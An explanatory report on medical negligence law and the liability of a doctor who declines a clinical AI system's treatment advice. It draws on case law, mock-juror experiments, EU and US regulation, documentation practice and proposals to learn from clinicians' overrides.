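A doctor breaches her duty when she falls below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a competent clinician in the same field and circumstances. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains how English courts apply this standard. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant or restraint. The court found no negligence because doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions. Under *Bolam*, a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. *Bolitho* (1997) made it explicit that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice if the doctors who support it cannot justify it.

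Courts in many American states protect doctors in a similar way if they follow a "respectable minority" of the profession.

These rules suit a case where the guidelines differ. Dr. Parker can cite the American guideline, but doctors who support monitoring do so only under certain conditions, such as a clear ultrasound of both legs. If she skipped the ultrasound, she cannot claim their support. English judges have also found it indefensible to skip an available test when the risk of serious harm was small but real.

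To prove causation, the patient has to show that it is more than 50 percent likely that the injury would not have happened without the breach. The classic English example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968). A night watchman drank tea containing arsenic, and a hospital doctor sent him away without examining him. The man died. The doctor had breached his duty, but the widow lost because her husband would have died even with proper care.

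### Three outcomes after a wrong treatment is declined

Suppose the full dose would have caused a serious bleed, Dr. Parker declines it, and her patient recovers. Courts award compensation for injuries, so the uninjured patient has no negligence claim. The same would be true if a doctor declined the dose because she disliked the software and never opened the record, although her hospital or professional regulator could still act.

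In a second case, the doctor's alternative is also wrong. Suppose Dr. Parker gives a clot-dissolving drug instead, and the patient bleeds into the brain. The full dose the system recommended would have caused an equally serious bleed. The patient's lawyer might argue that Dr. Parker should have followed the system, but this argument fails on causation because the patient would have suffered the same harm.

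The lawyer would do better to compare Dr. Parker with a competent doctor than with PE-TER. The 2026 guideline that Creager describes lists clot-dissolving drugs as harmful for patients with less severe clots. A competent doctor would probably have chosen monitoring, and the patient would probably not have bled. Dr. Parker was right to decline the full dose but is still negligent because of what she gave instead.

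The causation defence also depends on whether the full dose was wrong for this particular patient or only on average for similar patients. In the earlier illustration, it did more harm than good on average. Suppose Dr. Parker monitors such a patient instead of giving the full dose, and the patient has another clot. The full dose prevents four-fifths of new clots and carries only a 5 percent chance of an extra bleed, so the patient can show that following the system would probably have avoided the injury. Dr. Parker then has to win on breach, by showing that a competent doctor could decline a drug whose risks outweighed its benefits. She could rely on causation only with evidence that the full dose would probably have harmed this patient just as badly, for example if doctors later found an ulcer that had already begun to bleed.

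In the third case, the disease harms the patient despite reasonable care. Dr. Parker has an expert confirm a single clot, finds no clot in the legs and arranges follow-up, but a larger clot forms anyway. She has not breached her duty, because courts judge a decision by what a doctor could reasonably have known at the time. An override justified in this report's sense will therefore usually be lawful, even if it turns out wrong.

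The result may be different if the clinician left out the ultrasound. In the invented figures from before, 10 in 100 such patients have a leg clot, and 2 of those 10 will have another lung clot if untreated. If 3 in 100 patients have another lung clot overall, then 2 of those 3 had a leg clot that an ultrasound could have found. Treatment would have prevented four-fifths of those 2, or 1.6 of the 3 new clots (53 percent). The patient could therefore narrowly prove that the missing scan caused the injury, even though the scan would have found nothing in 90 of the 100 patients. If the drug prevented only 70 percent of clots, the figure would be 47 percent and the claim would fail. In practice, a court would also want evidence about this patient, such as a later scan showing an old clot in the leg.

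A doctor can also be negligent in what she tells the patient. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors in the UK have had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. If Dr. Parker never mentions that most patients with such a clot receive anticoagulants, the patient may have a claim even if monitoring was a sound choice. The patient would have to show that they would have chosen the drug and that it would probably have prevented a later clot.

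### Eight scenarios and a third option

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen published the best-known analysis of AI advice under American malpractice law, a set of eight scenarios. In one version, a patient has chronic migraines. The usual treatment, "Oldrug", has moderate side effects. "Newdrug", which is approved only for cancer patients, may reduce migraines dramatically but can have severe side effects. The doctor must prescribe one of the two, and only one is right for the patient.

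| Scenario | System recommends | Advice was | Doctor prescribes | Patient | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Right | Oldrug | Does well | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Right | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| 3 | Oldrug | Wrong | Oldrug | Injured | No |
| 4 | Oldrug | Wrong | Newdrug | Does well | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Right | Newdrug | Does well | No |
| 6 | Newdrug | Right | Oldrug | Injured | No |
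| 7 | Newdrug | Wrong | Newdrug | Injured | Yes |
| 8 | Newdrug | Wrong | Oldrug | Does well | No |

In scenarios 4 and 8, the doctor declines a wrong recommendation and is not liable because the patient does well. The design guarantees this result because there are only two drugs and one must be right, so a doctor who declines the wrong one always prescribes the right one. By contrast, PE-TER has four options, and the best plan for a patient may not be among them.

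The scenarios can be extended to a patient for whom both drugs are wrong. The doctor then declines wrong advice in either case, and her liability depends on what she prescribes instead. If the system recommends Newdrug and she prescribes Oldrug, the patient is injured, but she is probably not liable because she gave the usual treatment. If the system recommends Oldrug and she prescribes Newdrug, she is probably liable because she departed from the usual treatment, provided that a competent doctor would have found something better.

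Dr. Parker's position is closer to scenario 4, because the full dose is the usual treatment and she wants to do something less common. If her patient is harmed, she will need evidence that a respectable minority of doctors would also have monitored.

Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. They expect this to change if following AI advice becomes normal practice. Courts might then excuse the doctor in scenario 7, who followed unusual advice that turned out to be wrong. They think courts are less likely to start punishing the doctor in scenario 6 soon, who gave the usual treatment and ignored better advice, because the respectable minority rule protects older practices.

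### Is there a duty to follow a certified system?

English law currently imposes no general duty to follow AI advice, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. The article argues that such a duty could arise only if the hospital uses the tool lawfully, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. A doctor who departed from the advice would then have to explain why.

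The article discusses which explanations would be good enough for a doctor who declines to use an endorsed tool, and the same reasoning should apply to declining its advice. She could say that the patient differs from those the tool was designed for, that the patient gave an informed refusal, or that evidence shows the tool is biased. Unease and anecdotes would not be enough. Dr. Parker's memory of three bad recommendations might count as an anecdote, while a review of all 60 similar patients would be evidence.

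Lagioia and Contissa consider the doctor who follows the advice. They argue from legitimate expectation, dividing a decision into stages. Watson gathered and analysed information without human help, using criteria set by its designers that doctors often could not see. It then proposed several diagnoses and treatments, and the doctor chose among them and carried out the treatment. A doctor cannot reasonably supervise the stages she has no access to, so if the system has passed a full quality-assurance procedure, she may expect those stages to have been done correctly, and responsibility for a failure there should usually fall on the manufacturer. In some cases, the organisation that certified the system may also be liable. The doctor loses this protection if she ignores an alert about missing information, or if she knew or should have known that something relevant was missing.

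This principle protects doctors who follow a system but does not oblige them to follow it. Lagioia and Contissa suggest that certification may serve as a guarantee that the system is trustworthy, so it could still count against a doctor who declines a correct treatment. But if the treatment was wrong, the system did not perform as its certificate led people to expect, and the patient gains little by citing the certificate.

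A serious objection to the argument is that certification does not cover every patient. Even if a certificate shows that PE-TER met the requirements for its intended use, PE-TER may still weigh an old bleed incorrectly in a 75-year-old with kidney disease. Reliance is harder to justify when a doctor uses a tool outside its intended scope or for a group of patients for whom it has not been validated.

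Certifiers can also miss faults. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone even though a certification body had approved its quality system. As Lagioia and Contissa note, the EU's highest court held that the directive then in force did not itself give patients a right to damages from the certifier. The EU has since tightened the rules, and certifiers must now make unannounced inspections and test samples. These checks are better at detecting a fraudulent ingredient than a treatment recommendation that fails for one kind of patient.

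Lagioia and Contissa can reply that their exceptions already cover unusual patients, since a doctor with good evidence against the advice is not allowed to rely on it. But this leaves the doctor least protected when treating the patients she most needs guidance on. She has to defend her own choice if she declines the advice, and a court may say she should have noticed the earlier bleed if she follows it.

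### What jurors think of doctors who decline advice

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an approved AI system advises on chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the usual dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

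*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. The study recruited German physicians as well as members of the public because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Advice and response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
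|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper gives one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07 on a seven-point scale, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to give the usual dose. Dr. Parker also wants to decline the usual treatment, but the experiment does not test her case because no version includes a physician who declines wrong advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that both physicians who rejected the advice had rejected correct advice, and their patients were harmed as a result.

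The follow-up study has the same limitation, because Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that causation was not in dispute. When a doctor has declined a wrong treatment, causation may be the main issue between the two sides.

The ratings are still useful as indirect evidence, because a real jury will not know for certain that the advice was wrong. The patient's lawyer will say it was right, and the doctor will need an expert to show that it was wrong. If she fails to persuade the jurors, they may see her much as participants saw the physicians in the experiment.

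Even so, the penalty for declining may be smaller than it appeared in the first study. Americans rated accepting the usual dose 1.90 points higher than rejecting it in 2020, but only 0.71 points higher in 2023. In the story, the physician who rejected the usual dose gave five times as much of a toxic drug, which is more alarming than monitoring a stable patient. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German physicians, like the public, consider both the advice and the usual standard of care. However, their study of only 248 physicians did not find a statistically significant interaction between the two.

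Radiology provides further indirect evidence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

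Participants were more lenient when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right. Dr. Parker's lawyer should therefore tell the jury how often PE-TER is wrong, ideally for patients with a small clot and an earlier bleed. But this study too concerns a doctor who missed something the AI got right, and a missed diagnosis is easier to prove than a wrong treatment.

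In a newer experiment, published in *Nature Health* and described in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), mock jurors were more favourable to a radiologist who read a CT scan twice, first alone and then with the AI's findings. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which appears to be a preprint of the same study, reports 282 participants. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers used the same hypothetical case as in their earlier work. If the result applies to treatment, Dr. Parker would look more careful by choosing a plan before seeing PE-TER's advice and then reconsidering it.

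### How fear of liability changes what doctors do

Patients may lose confidence in a doctor who disagrees with software, even if nobody sues. In a project funded by the MPS Foundation, which is linked to the Medical Protection Society, a doctors' defence organisation, a patient panel reviewed six scenarios in which clinicians consulted an AI system. When the clinician and the AI disagreed, panel members felt anxious and unsure whom to believe. They also wondered why a clinic would use a system whose advice its doctors did not follow.

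One scenario resembles the lung clot case, except that the patient had no strong preference. National guidance on the decision was unclear, and the patient came to harm afterward. The panel expected people to blame the clinician whether she accepted or rejected the advice, but especially if she rejected it. A panel's discussion can show what worries patients, but not how often they would sue or win.

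The project's researchers fear that clinicians will respond by choosing a treatment they consider slightly worse, because agreeing with the AI seems safer. Better training in spotting errors can help with automation bias, but it would not help these clinicians because they have already spotted the error.

Doctors can also avoid the problem by never consulting the system. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, use a mathematical model to examine when doctors would do this. In the model, a physician chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment and is unsure which is right for the patient. She can first consult an AI, which is usually but not always correct. Consulting it may earn her a fee, but it also creates evidence that a patient could use against her.

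In a simplified example with invented numbers, a doctor intends to give the nonstandard treatment whatever the AI recommends, and every wrong choice harms the patient. If she is 95 percent sure of her plan, she will be wrong for 5 patients in 100, and an AI that is right 90 percent of the time will have contradicted her in 4.5 of those cases. If she is only 70 percent sure, she will be wrong for 30 patients in 100, and the same AI will have contradicted her in 27 of those cases. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time will have contradicted her in 29.7 of the 30.

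Consulting the AI is therefore least risky for her when she hardly needs it. Dai and Singh use a model to predict that physicians may consult an AI in easy cases and avoid it in harder ones, and that a more accurate AI can make them more reluctant to use it for some patients. They assume that a physician can choose not to see the AI's advice, which Dr. Parker can't do in a hospital where PE-TER's advice appears automatically.

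Dai and Singh also compare two liability rules. Under what they consider the current rule, a doctor who gives the standard treatment is protected whatever the AI recommended. Under a possible future rule, a doctor would be liable for harm whenever she departed from the AI's advice. They find that neither rule is better for all patients.

The future rule would work badly when the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends a dangerous nonstandard drug, the doctor gives the standard one, and the patient dies of the disease anyway. The doctor would be liable even though the recommended drug would also have harmed the patient. A court could avoid this by asking, as it would in an ordinary negligence case, whether following the advice would have prevented the death.

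### Statutes, regulators and the first claims

Few statutes deal directly with doctors who decline AI advice, but several assume that doctors may decline it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the power to override them. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) notes that the article does not explain in detail how to make this oversight effective. The paper describes a clinic that assigns its doctors to check an AI's output but gives them so many patients that they can only approve it. A doctor there risks becoming a "liability sponge", absorbing blame that belongs partly to the hospital or the manufacturer.

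The same risk exists when a doctor declines the treatment. If she has two minutes to choose an alternative and chooses badly, the hospital that set her schedule shares responsibility for the mistake. Giorgetti and colleagues recommend training and enough time to evaluate the system's output.

The duties in Article 14 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Dr. Parker is still free to decline the treatment, because that freedom comes from her ordinary role as the treating doctor.

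Once the duties apply, hospitals will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That duty could matter in court if a log is missing. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* cites an English case in which the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because an employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments. A judge might draw a similar inference against a hospital that deleted PE-TER's output despite a duty to keep it. In another case, the court refused to draw such an inference because nobody had a duty to keep the missing record.

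The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence, but must still show that the defect caused the injury. If Dr. Parker declines the full dose, PE-TER's defect will usually have caused no injury, and the patient will have no claim against its developer.

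A partial override could make this harder to decide. Suppose Dr. Parker would have given no drug, but PE-TER's advice leads her to prescribe a short course, which causes a bleed. The defect then contributed to the injury even though she did not follow the recommendation. A court might have to divide responsibility between the software and her.

The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove. Negligence therefore remains mostly a matter of national law.

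Italy's 2025 AI law, Law 132, goes further than most countries' laws in defining the doctor's role. It gives patients the right to know when AI is used in their care, and it allows AI to support diagnosis and the choice of treatment but leaves the decision to the medical professional. This makes it hard to argue in Italy that a doctor was negligent merely for disagreeing with an AI system, but it does not excuse a poor decision.

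The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support rests on a similar assumption. Some software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. But the guidance does not set the standard of care, and American law still holds physicians responsible for malpractice whether or not they used AI, as AJMC explains. Brian Sheppard, a law professor it interviewed, says software companies usually face little risk of liability in these cases.

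NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that mention AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites. It is unclear from this description whether AI caused any of the injuries or whether any doctor declined its advice. The medical magazine Pulse quoted a government spokesperson in 2026 as saying that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on AI liability.

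Professional regulators can act even when a patient was not injured. The health news outlet HSJ found that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the other six at the first stage. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received five referrals over a similar period. These numbers are small and do not show whether the clinicians had trusted AI too much or too little.

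### Compensation without proof of fault

A patient can suffer a serious injury and receive nothing because nobody was negligent, or because the patient cannot prove who was. Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, in which a public scheme pays for unexpected injuries from medical care without a lawsuit. A patient injured after a doctor used AI may not know whether to sue the developer or the hospital, which could be liable as the doctor's employer or as the provider of an unsafe system. Finding out takes time and money, and the reason for the system's error may be impossible to explain.

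New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. It pays for treatment injuries that are not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, and patients who qualify cannot sue for damages. Patients had to show medical error from 1992 until 2005, when the country dropped that requirement. General taxation and a levy on workers fund the payments.

No-fault compensation could also reduce the pressure on doctors to agree with software. Dr. Parker would have less reason to prescribe a full dose she thinks is wrong if a bad outcome could not lead to a lawsuit. Supporters add that clinicians would report errors more readily, which would help hospitals find where a system is unreliable.

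The main objection to these schemes is cost. In an invented example, 100 patients are injured and 20 can prove negligence. If each of the 20 receives £100,000 and each case costs £50,000 in legal fees, the total is £3 million. A scheme that paid all 100 patients £100,000 each, with administrative costs of £5,000 per patient, would cost £10.5 million. To keep the total at £3 million, it could pay each patient only £25,000. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that projected cost is the most common barrier to adopting these schemes, and that New Zealand's reforms increased spending as well as access to compensation.

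Critics also worry that doctors will be less careful if nobody has to establish fault. Regulators could still discipline them, but the first complaints about AI suggest that few cases lead to discipline.

A no-fault scheme would not settle every dispute about a declined treatment either. New Zealand's rules take account of the patient's underlying condition, so if Dr. Parker's patient had another clot during monitoring, the scheme's staff would still have to decide whether the care or the disease caused the injury. A court would face much the same question, but under the scheme the patient would not have to prove that Dr. Parker did anything wrong.

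## What should happen after the treatment is declined?

When Dr. Parker declines the full dose, her patient still has a clot in the lung and needs a plan for it. She should first record that she accepts the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. If the record shows only that she rejected PE-TER's output, a doctor on the next shift may think she doubted the clot, and the patient may go home without follow-up. She should also have an expert reread the scan if nobody has done so yet.

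She then needs separate reasons for the treatment she chooses instead. Even if the full dose is wrong for this patient, it doesn't follow that monitoring, a short course or a filter is right. One test is whether she could defend her order if PE-TER had made no recommendation. She could defend it with "single small clot, no clot in the legs, high risk of bleeding", but not with "less than PE-TER recommended".

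The patient should hear those reasons before Dr. Parker signs the order. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis and the options herself, and an AI-generated list of risks can't replace that conversation. She should also disclose when and how she used AI. Dr. Parker could hardly do that honestly without mentioning that she declined part of its advice. Since the plan is monitoring, the patient also needs to know which symptoms to watch for and whom to call.

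If there is time, she should ask a colleague who has not yet heard her view. She should also decide in advance when she will review the decision and what would change her mind. For example, she should reconsider the drug she declined if a repeat ultrasound finds a clot in the leg, because in the earlier illustration such a clot raised the risk of another lung clot enough to make the full dose worthwhile. Deciding this now will make it easier to drop a plan she has already defended to the patient and a colleague.

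### Writing it down

A note for the lung clot case might read as follows. The clinical details beyond the published case are invented.

> 14:20. CT shows a single subsegmental pulmonary embolism, which Dr. Lee (radiology) confirmed on a second reading. I accept this diagnosis. At 13:45, PE-TER (version 3.1) recommended a full-dose anticoagulant. I did not prescribe it because the patient had a stomach bleed two years ago that needed transfusion, and kidney function is moderately reduced today. PE-TER's input screen shows the kidney result but not the bleed. I plan to monitor the patient closely without an anticoagulant. The patient is stable, with no active cancer and no clot in either leg on ultrasound. Kidney disease also raises the risk of clots, which counts against this plan. The patient understands that most people with this finding receive the drug and that another clot could be fatal,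 but prefers monitoring. Dr. Shah (haematology) agreed by phone. We will review the patient at 18:00 and 08:00 and repeat the leg ultrasound in 7 days. We will reconsider an anticoagulant if a leg clot appears, blood pressure falls or oxygen need rises. I have reported the missing bleed to the software safety team.

If Dr. Parker wrote only "AI advice not followed", a colleague reading the note at midnight would not know whether she doubted the clot or only the drug, why she withheld the drug, or when to start it. Nobody could use the note to find a fault in PE-TER either.

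The longer note does not claim that PE-TER was wrong, because Dr. Parker cannot know that. She should write it before she learns how the patient fares, because after a bad outcome even an honest doctor may remember her reasons differently. The version and time matter too. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists the platform, the time and the data sources among the details that should be available for later review. The paper is about advice that patients bring from their own apps, but the same details would help an engineer find PE-TER's recommendation in the logs.

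### What professional bodies ask for

The FSMB expects a doctor who departs from AI advice to document why, and to be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. A doctor who follows the advice should also be able to give a reason. Following AI advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

Under FSMB's policy, a doctor's reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice "would not uphold the standard of care". Dr. Parker could not truthfully write that in the lung clot case, because the European guideline generally supports anticoagulation. Nor could a doctor whose patient refuses a sound treatment. The word "generally" leaves room for these cases, but it would be better to ask doctors to explain why the chosen treatment suits the patient. The policy may change, since FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces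 New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will review it and recommend practices on documentation and other subjects.

The Medical Council of New Zealand asks for less documentation. Under its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), doctors should note when AI influences a decision, but they have to explain declining its advice only if this has significant implications for the patient's care. Withholding an anticoagulant clearly does, while changing the time of a routine blood test usually does not. Doctors who have to justify every such change will soon paste in the same sentence each time.

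The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) applies its ordinary professional standards to doctors' use of AI. According to its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and should discuss other options and any uncertainty with the patient. Those who create, test and update a tool, including employers, remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use.

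The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors rather than regulates them, so its policies often concern what others owe doctors. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that in June AMA delegates backed giving physicians enough information to make sound decisions with AI tools, which may include the sources and strength of the evidence. If PE-TER displayed "few patients with an earlier bleed" beside its recommendation, Dr. Parker would know how much weight to give it.

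### Reporting a suspected error

The GMC requires UK doctors to report incidents involving medical devices, including software, that put someone's safety at risk "or have the potential to do so". A doctor who catches a dangerous recommendation before it harms anyone may therefore still have to report it.

If PE-TER had the bleeding history but gave it less weight than Dr. Parker did, the case is a disagreement rather than an incident, and it belongs in the hospital's routine review. If PE-TER never read the history, or recommended heparin for a patient who was bleeding heavily, she should report a suspected fault at once. She does not need to prove the fault first, because the people who receive the report can look for it in other patients' records.

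The clinician's report should include the software version, the time, the recommendation and the information the system had. It should also say that the diagnosis was right. Otherwise the hospital might switch off a working clot detector while the faulty dosing advice continues to affect other patients.

### Legal protection for doctors who decline

A doctor who declines AI advice may worry about her employer as well as a lawsuit. As of early December 2026, the main new American rule on this is California's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes it as requiring hospitals, clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes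 a duty to preserve the professional's ability to exercise that judgement.

The two law firms' summaries could lead to different practices. A hospital can preserve doctors' ability to decline the advice by giving them time and a way to do so. To ensure that doctors exercise judgement, the hospital would also have to check that those who accept the advice have thought about it.

A stronger bill, AB 2575, failed. According to Holland & Knight, it would have banned retaliation against workers who used their professional judgement in relying on a decision support system or declining to. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves them of liability. National Nurses United (2026), a union that supported the bill, said this would keep companies from scapegoating the health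 worker who used the tool.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He thought its "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical and said the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection is more serious, because it takes clinical knowledge to distinguish a doctor punished for a justified override from one disciplined for repeatedly ignoring kidney warnings. But a medical panel could have advised the commissioner, so the objection is a better reason to change the procedure than to abandon the protection.

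Senator Edward Markey introduced the Right to Override Act in October 2025. MeriTalk reports that it would keep clinicians who override AI anonymous and protect whistleblowers. The congress.wiki page *Right to Override Act* lists no progress since the day the bill was introduced and notes that courts could still obtain override records in malpractice cases. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

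NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 AMA delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline an AI recommendation. The vote does not change the law. A law that protected every refusal would also protect a doctor who dislikes the software and never opens the patient's record, so any such law should require the doctor to have had reasons that were good at the time.

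### What the hospital must provide

A doctor's right to decline a recommendation is of little use without time to check it. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, warns that institutions often press professionals to approve AI recommendations quickly, especially where volume is high. Hospitals can reduce that pressure by setting workloads that leave time for checking and by not using a doctor's rate of agreement with the software as a performance target.

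Dr. Parker also needs to see a list of the facts PE-TER used, with the time of each, so she can check whether it had her patient's earlier bleed and today's kidney result. She should be able to correct the list and run the system again. If she adds the bleed and PE-TER then recommends monitoring, the omission probably explains the disagreement. California's SB 503, another law that takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to give hospitals documentation on training data and performance, as Holland & Knight explain. That will help a hospital choose a system, but it will not show which facts the system used for a particular patient.

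The software should record the diagnosis and the treatment as separate decisions and let the clinician accept, change or decline each one. With a single "reject" button, Dr. Parker's partial override would look the same as a finding that there was no clot. In its 2025 statement on AI, the World Medical Association calls for ways to track AI recommendations against doctors' final decisions. Those records would be misleading if the software could not distinguish a declined treatment from a rejected diagnosis.

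Hospitals need to review acceptances as well as overrides. Suppose PE-TER gives 1,000 recommendations in a year and doctors decline 50. Reviewers who do not know what PE-TER advised check all 50 cases and find that 20 of the recommendations were wrong. They also check a random 100 of the 950 accepted recommendations and find 4 wrong, which suggests about 38 wrong among the 950. The doctors therefore caught about 20 of 58 wrong recommendations, or 34 percent, and a review of overrides alone would have missed the rest. The estimate is rough, because 4 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with anything from about 10 to 94 among the 950, but it is reason enough for the hospital to check more.

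Doctors will write less candid notes if they expect the hospital to use those notes against them. The WMA says institutions must not repurpose data about clinicians to penalise them. Taken literally, this rule could stop a hospital from acting on a dangerous pattern it had found. A sensible compromise is to use the reviews for feedback and training, and to open a separate investigation, with its own evidence, when a doctor seems to be putting patients at risk.

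### Can the system learn from overrides?

If doctors keep declining the same advice, developers could use their decisions to improve it. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train chatbots. In that method, people compare two answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. An override contains a similar comparison. Dr. Parker, for example, preferred monitoring to the full dose for this patient.

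The method has six steps.

1. The software records the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the doctor accepted, changed or rejected it, what she ordered instead and, later, how the patient fared.
2. A classifier estimates why she overrode the advice.
3. The software turns the decision into a preference, such as "monitoring over full dose".
4. It gives more weight to doctors it rates as more capable in that area of medicine.
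5. It alternates between two models. One scores treatments, and the other estimates each doctor's capability from how well the first model predicts her choices. Each update of one changes the other.
6. Developers check the result against patients' outcomes in data they had set aside. If the treatments it prefers go with worse outcomes, they reject it and start again.

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override, each of which calls for a different change. The examples in the table are invented.

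| Reason | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | PE-TER never received the earlier bleed | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | Dr. Parker has the same facts but gives the bleed more weight | The scores for the treatments |
| Workflow | Dr. Parker agrees, but nobody can start the drug until evening | Nothing |
| Protocol | The hospital requires a specialist's approval first | The system's record of local rules |
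| Capability | A doctor has never adjusted heparin for kidney disease and avoids it | The estimate of the doctor's skill, and the help the system offers |

The capability category addresses what Singh and colleagues call "suppression bias". In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug for heart failure, because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that only counted refusals would stop recommending a good drug.

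Their remedy is to give each doctor a capability score κ between 0 and 1, and a weight

β = β₀ + β₁κ,

where β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers that the developers choose. Suppose the 35 hesitant clinicians have a κ of 0.2 and the other 15 have a κ of 0.9. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the weights are 0.3 and 1.0, so the 15 acceptances outweigh the 35 overrides by 15 to 10.5. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the weights are 1.1 and 1.45, and the overrides win by 38.5 to about 21.8. This treats the method as a simple weighted vote, but it shows that the remedy depends on numbers for which the proposal gives no values.

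A deeper problem lies in how the method treats poor judgement. It assumes that the probability of preferring treatment A to treatment B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

If A is better by 2 units, a doctor with a weight of 1.0 prefers it 88 percent of the time, and one with a weight of 0.3 prefers it 65 percent. Even the least capable doctor is right more often than not, so her mistakes are random noise. But the hesitant clinicians in the example consistently avoid the better drug. Fear of liability and habit also push doctors in one direction, and neither has its own category. The classifier might label some of these overrides as a lack of capability, but the label would be a guess, because doctors rarely record that they were afraid of a lawsuit.

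The capability estimate is also partly circular. Suppose most doctors accept the full dose without checking and Dr. Parker declines it for good reasons. A model that has learned from the majority will predict her choices badly, rate her as less capable and give her objections less weight. Singh and colleagues add the check against outcomes because they recognise this problem.

That check is difficult because nobody sees the outcome of the treatment the doctor declined. Suppose doctors accept the full dose for average patients and choose monitoring for those likely to bleed. On the earlier illustrative figures, counting only new clots and the extra bleeds from the drug, 100 high-risk patients have 3 clots under monitoring. The full dose would have given them 0.6 clots and 5 bleeds, or 5.6 events, so the doctors were right to decline it. But 100 average patients on the full dose have 0.6 clots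 and 1 bleed, or 1.6 events, so comparing the two groups' actual outcomes would make the overrides seem to have nearly doubled the harm.

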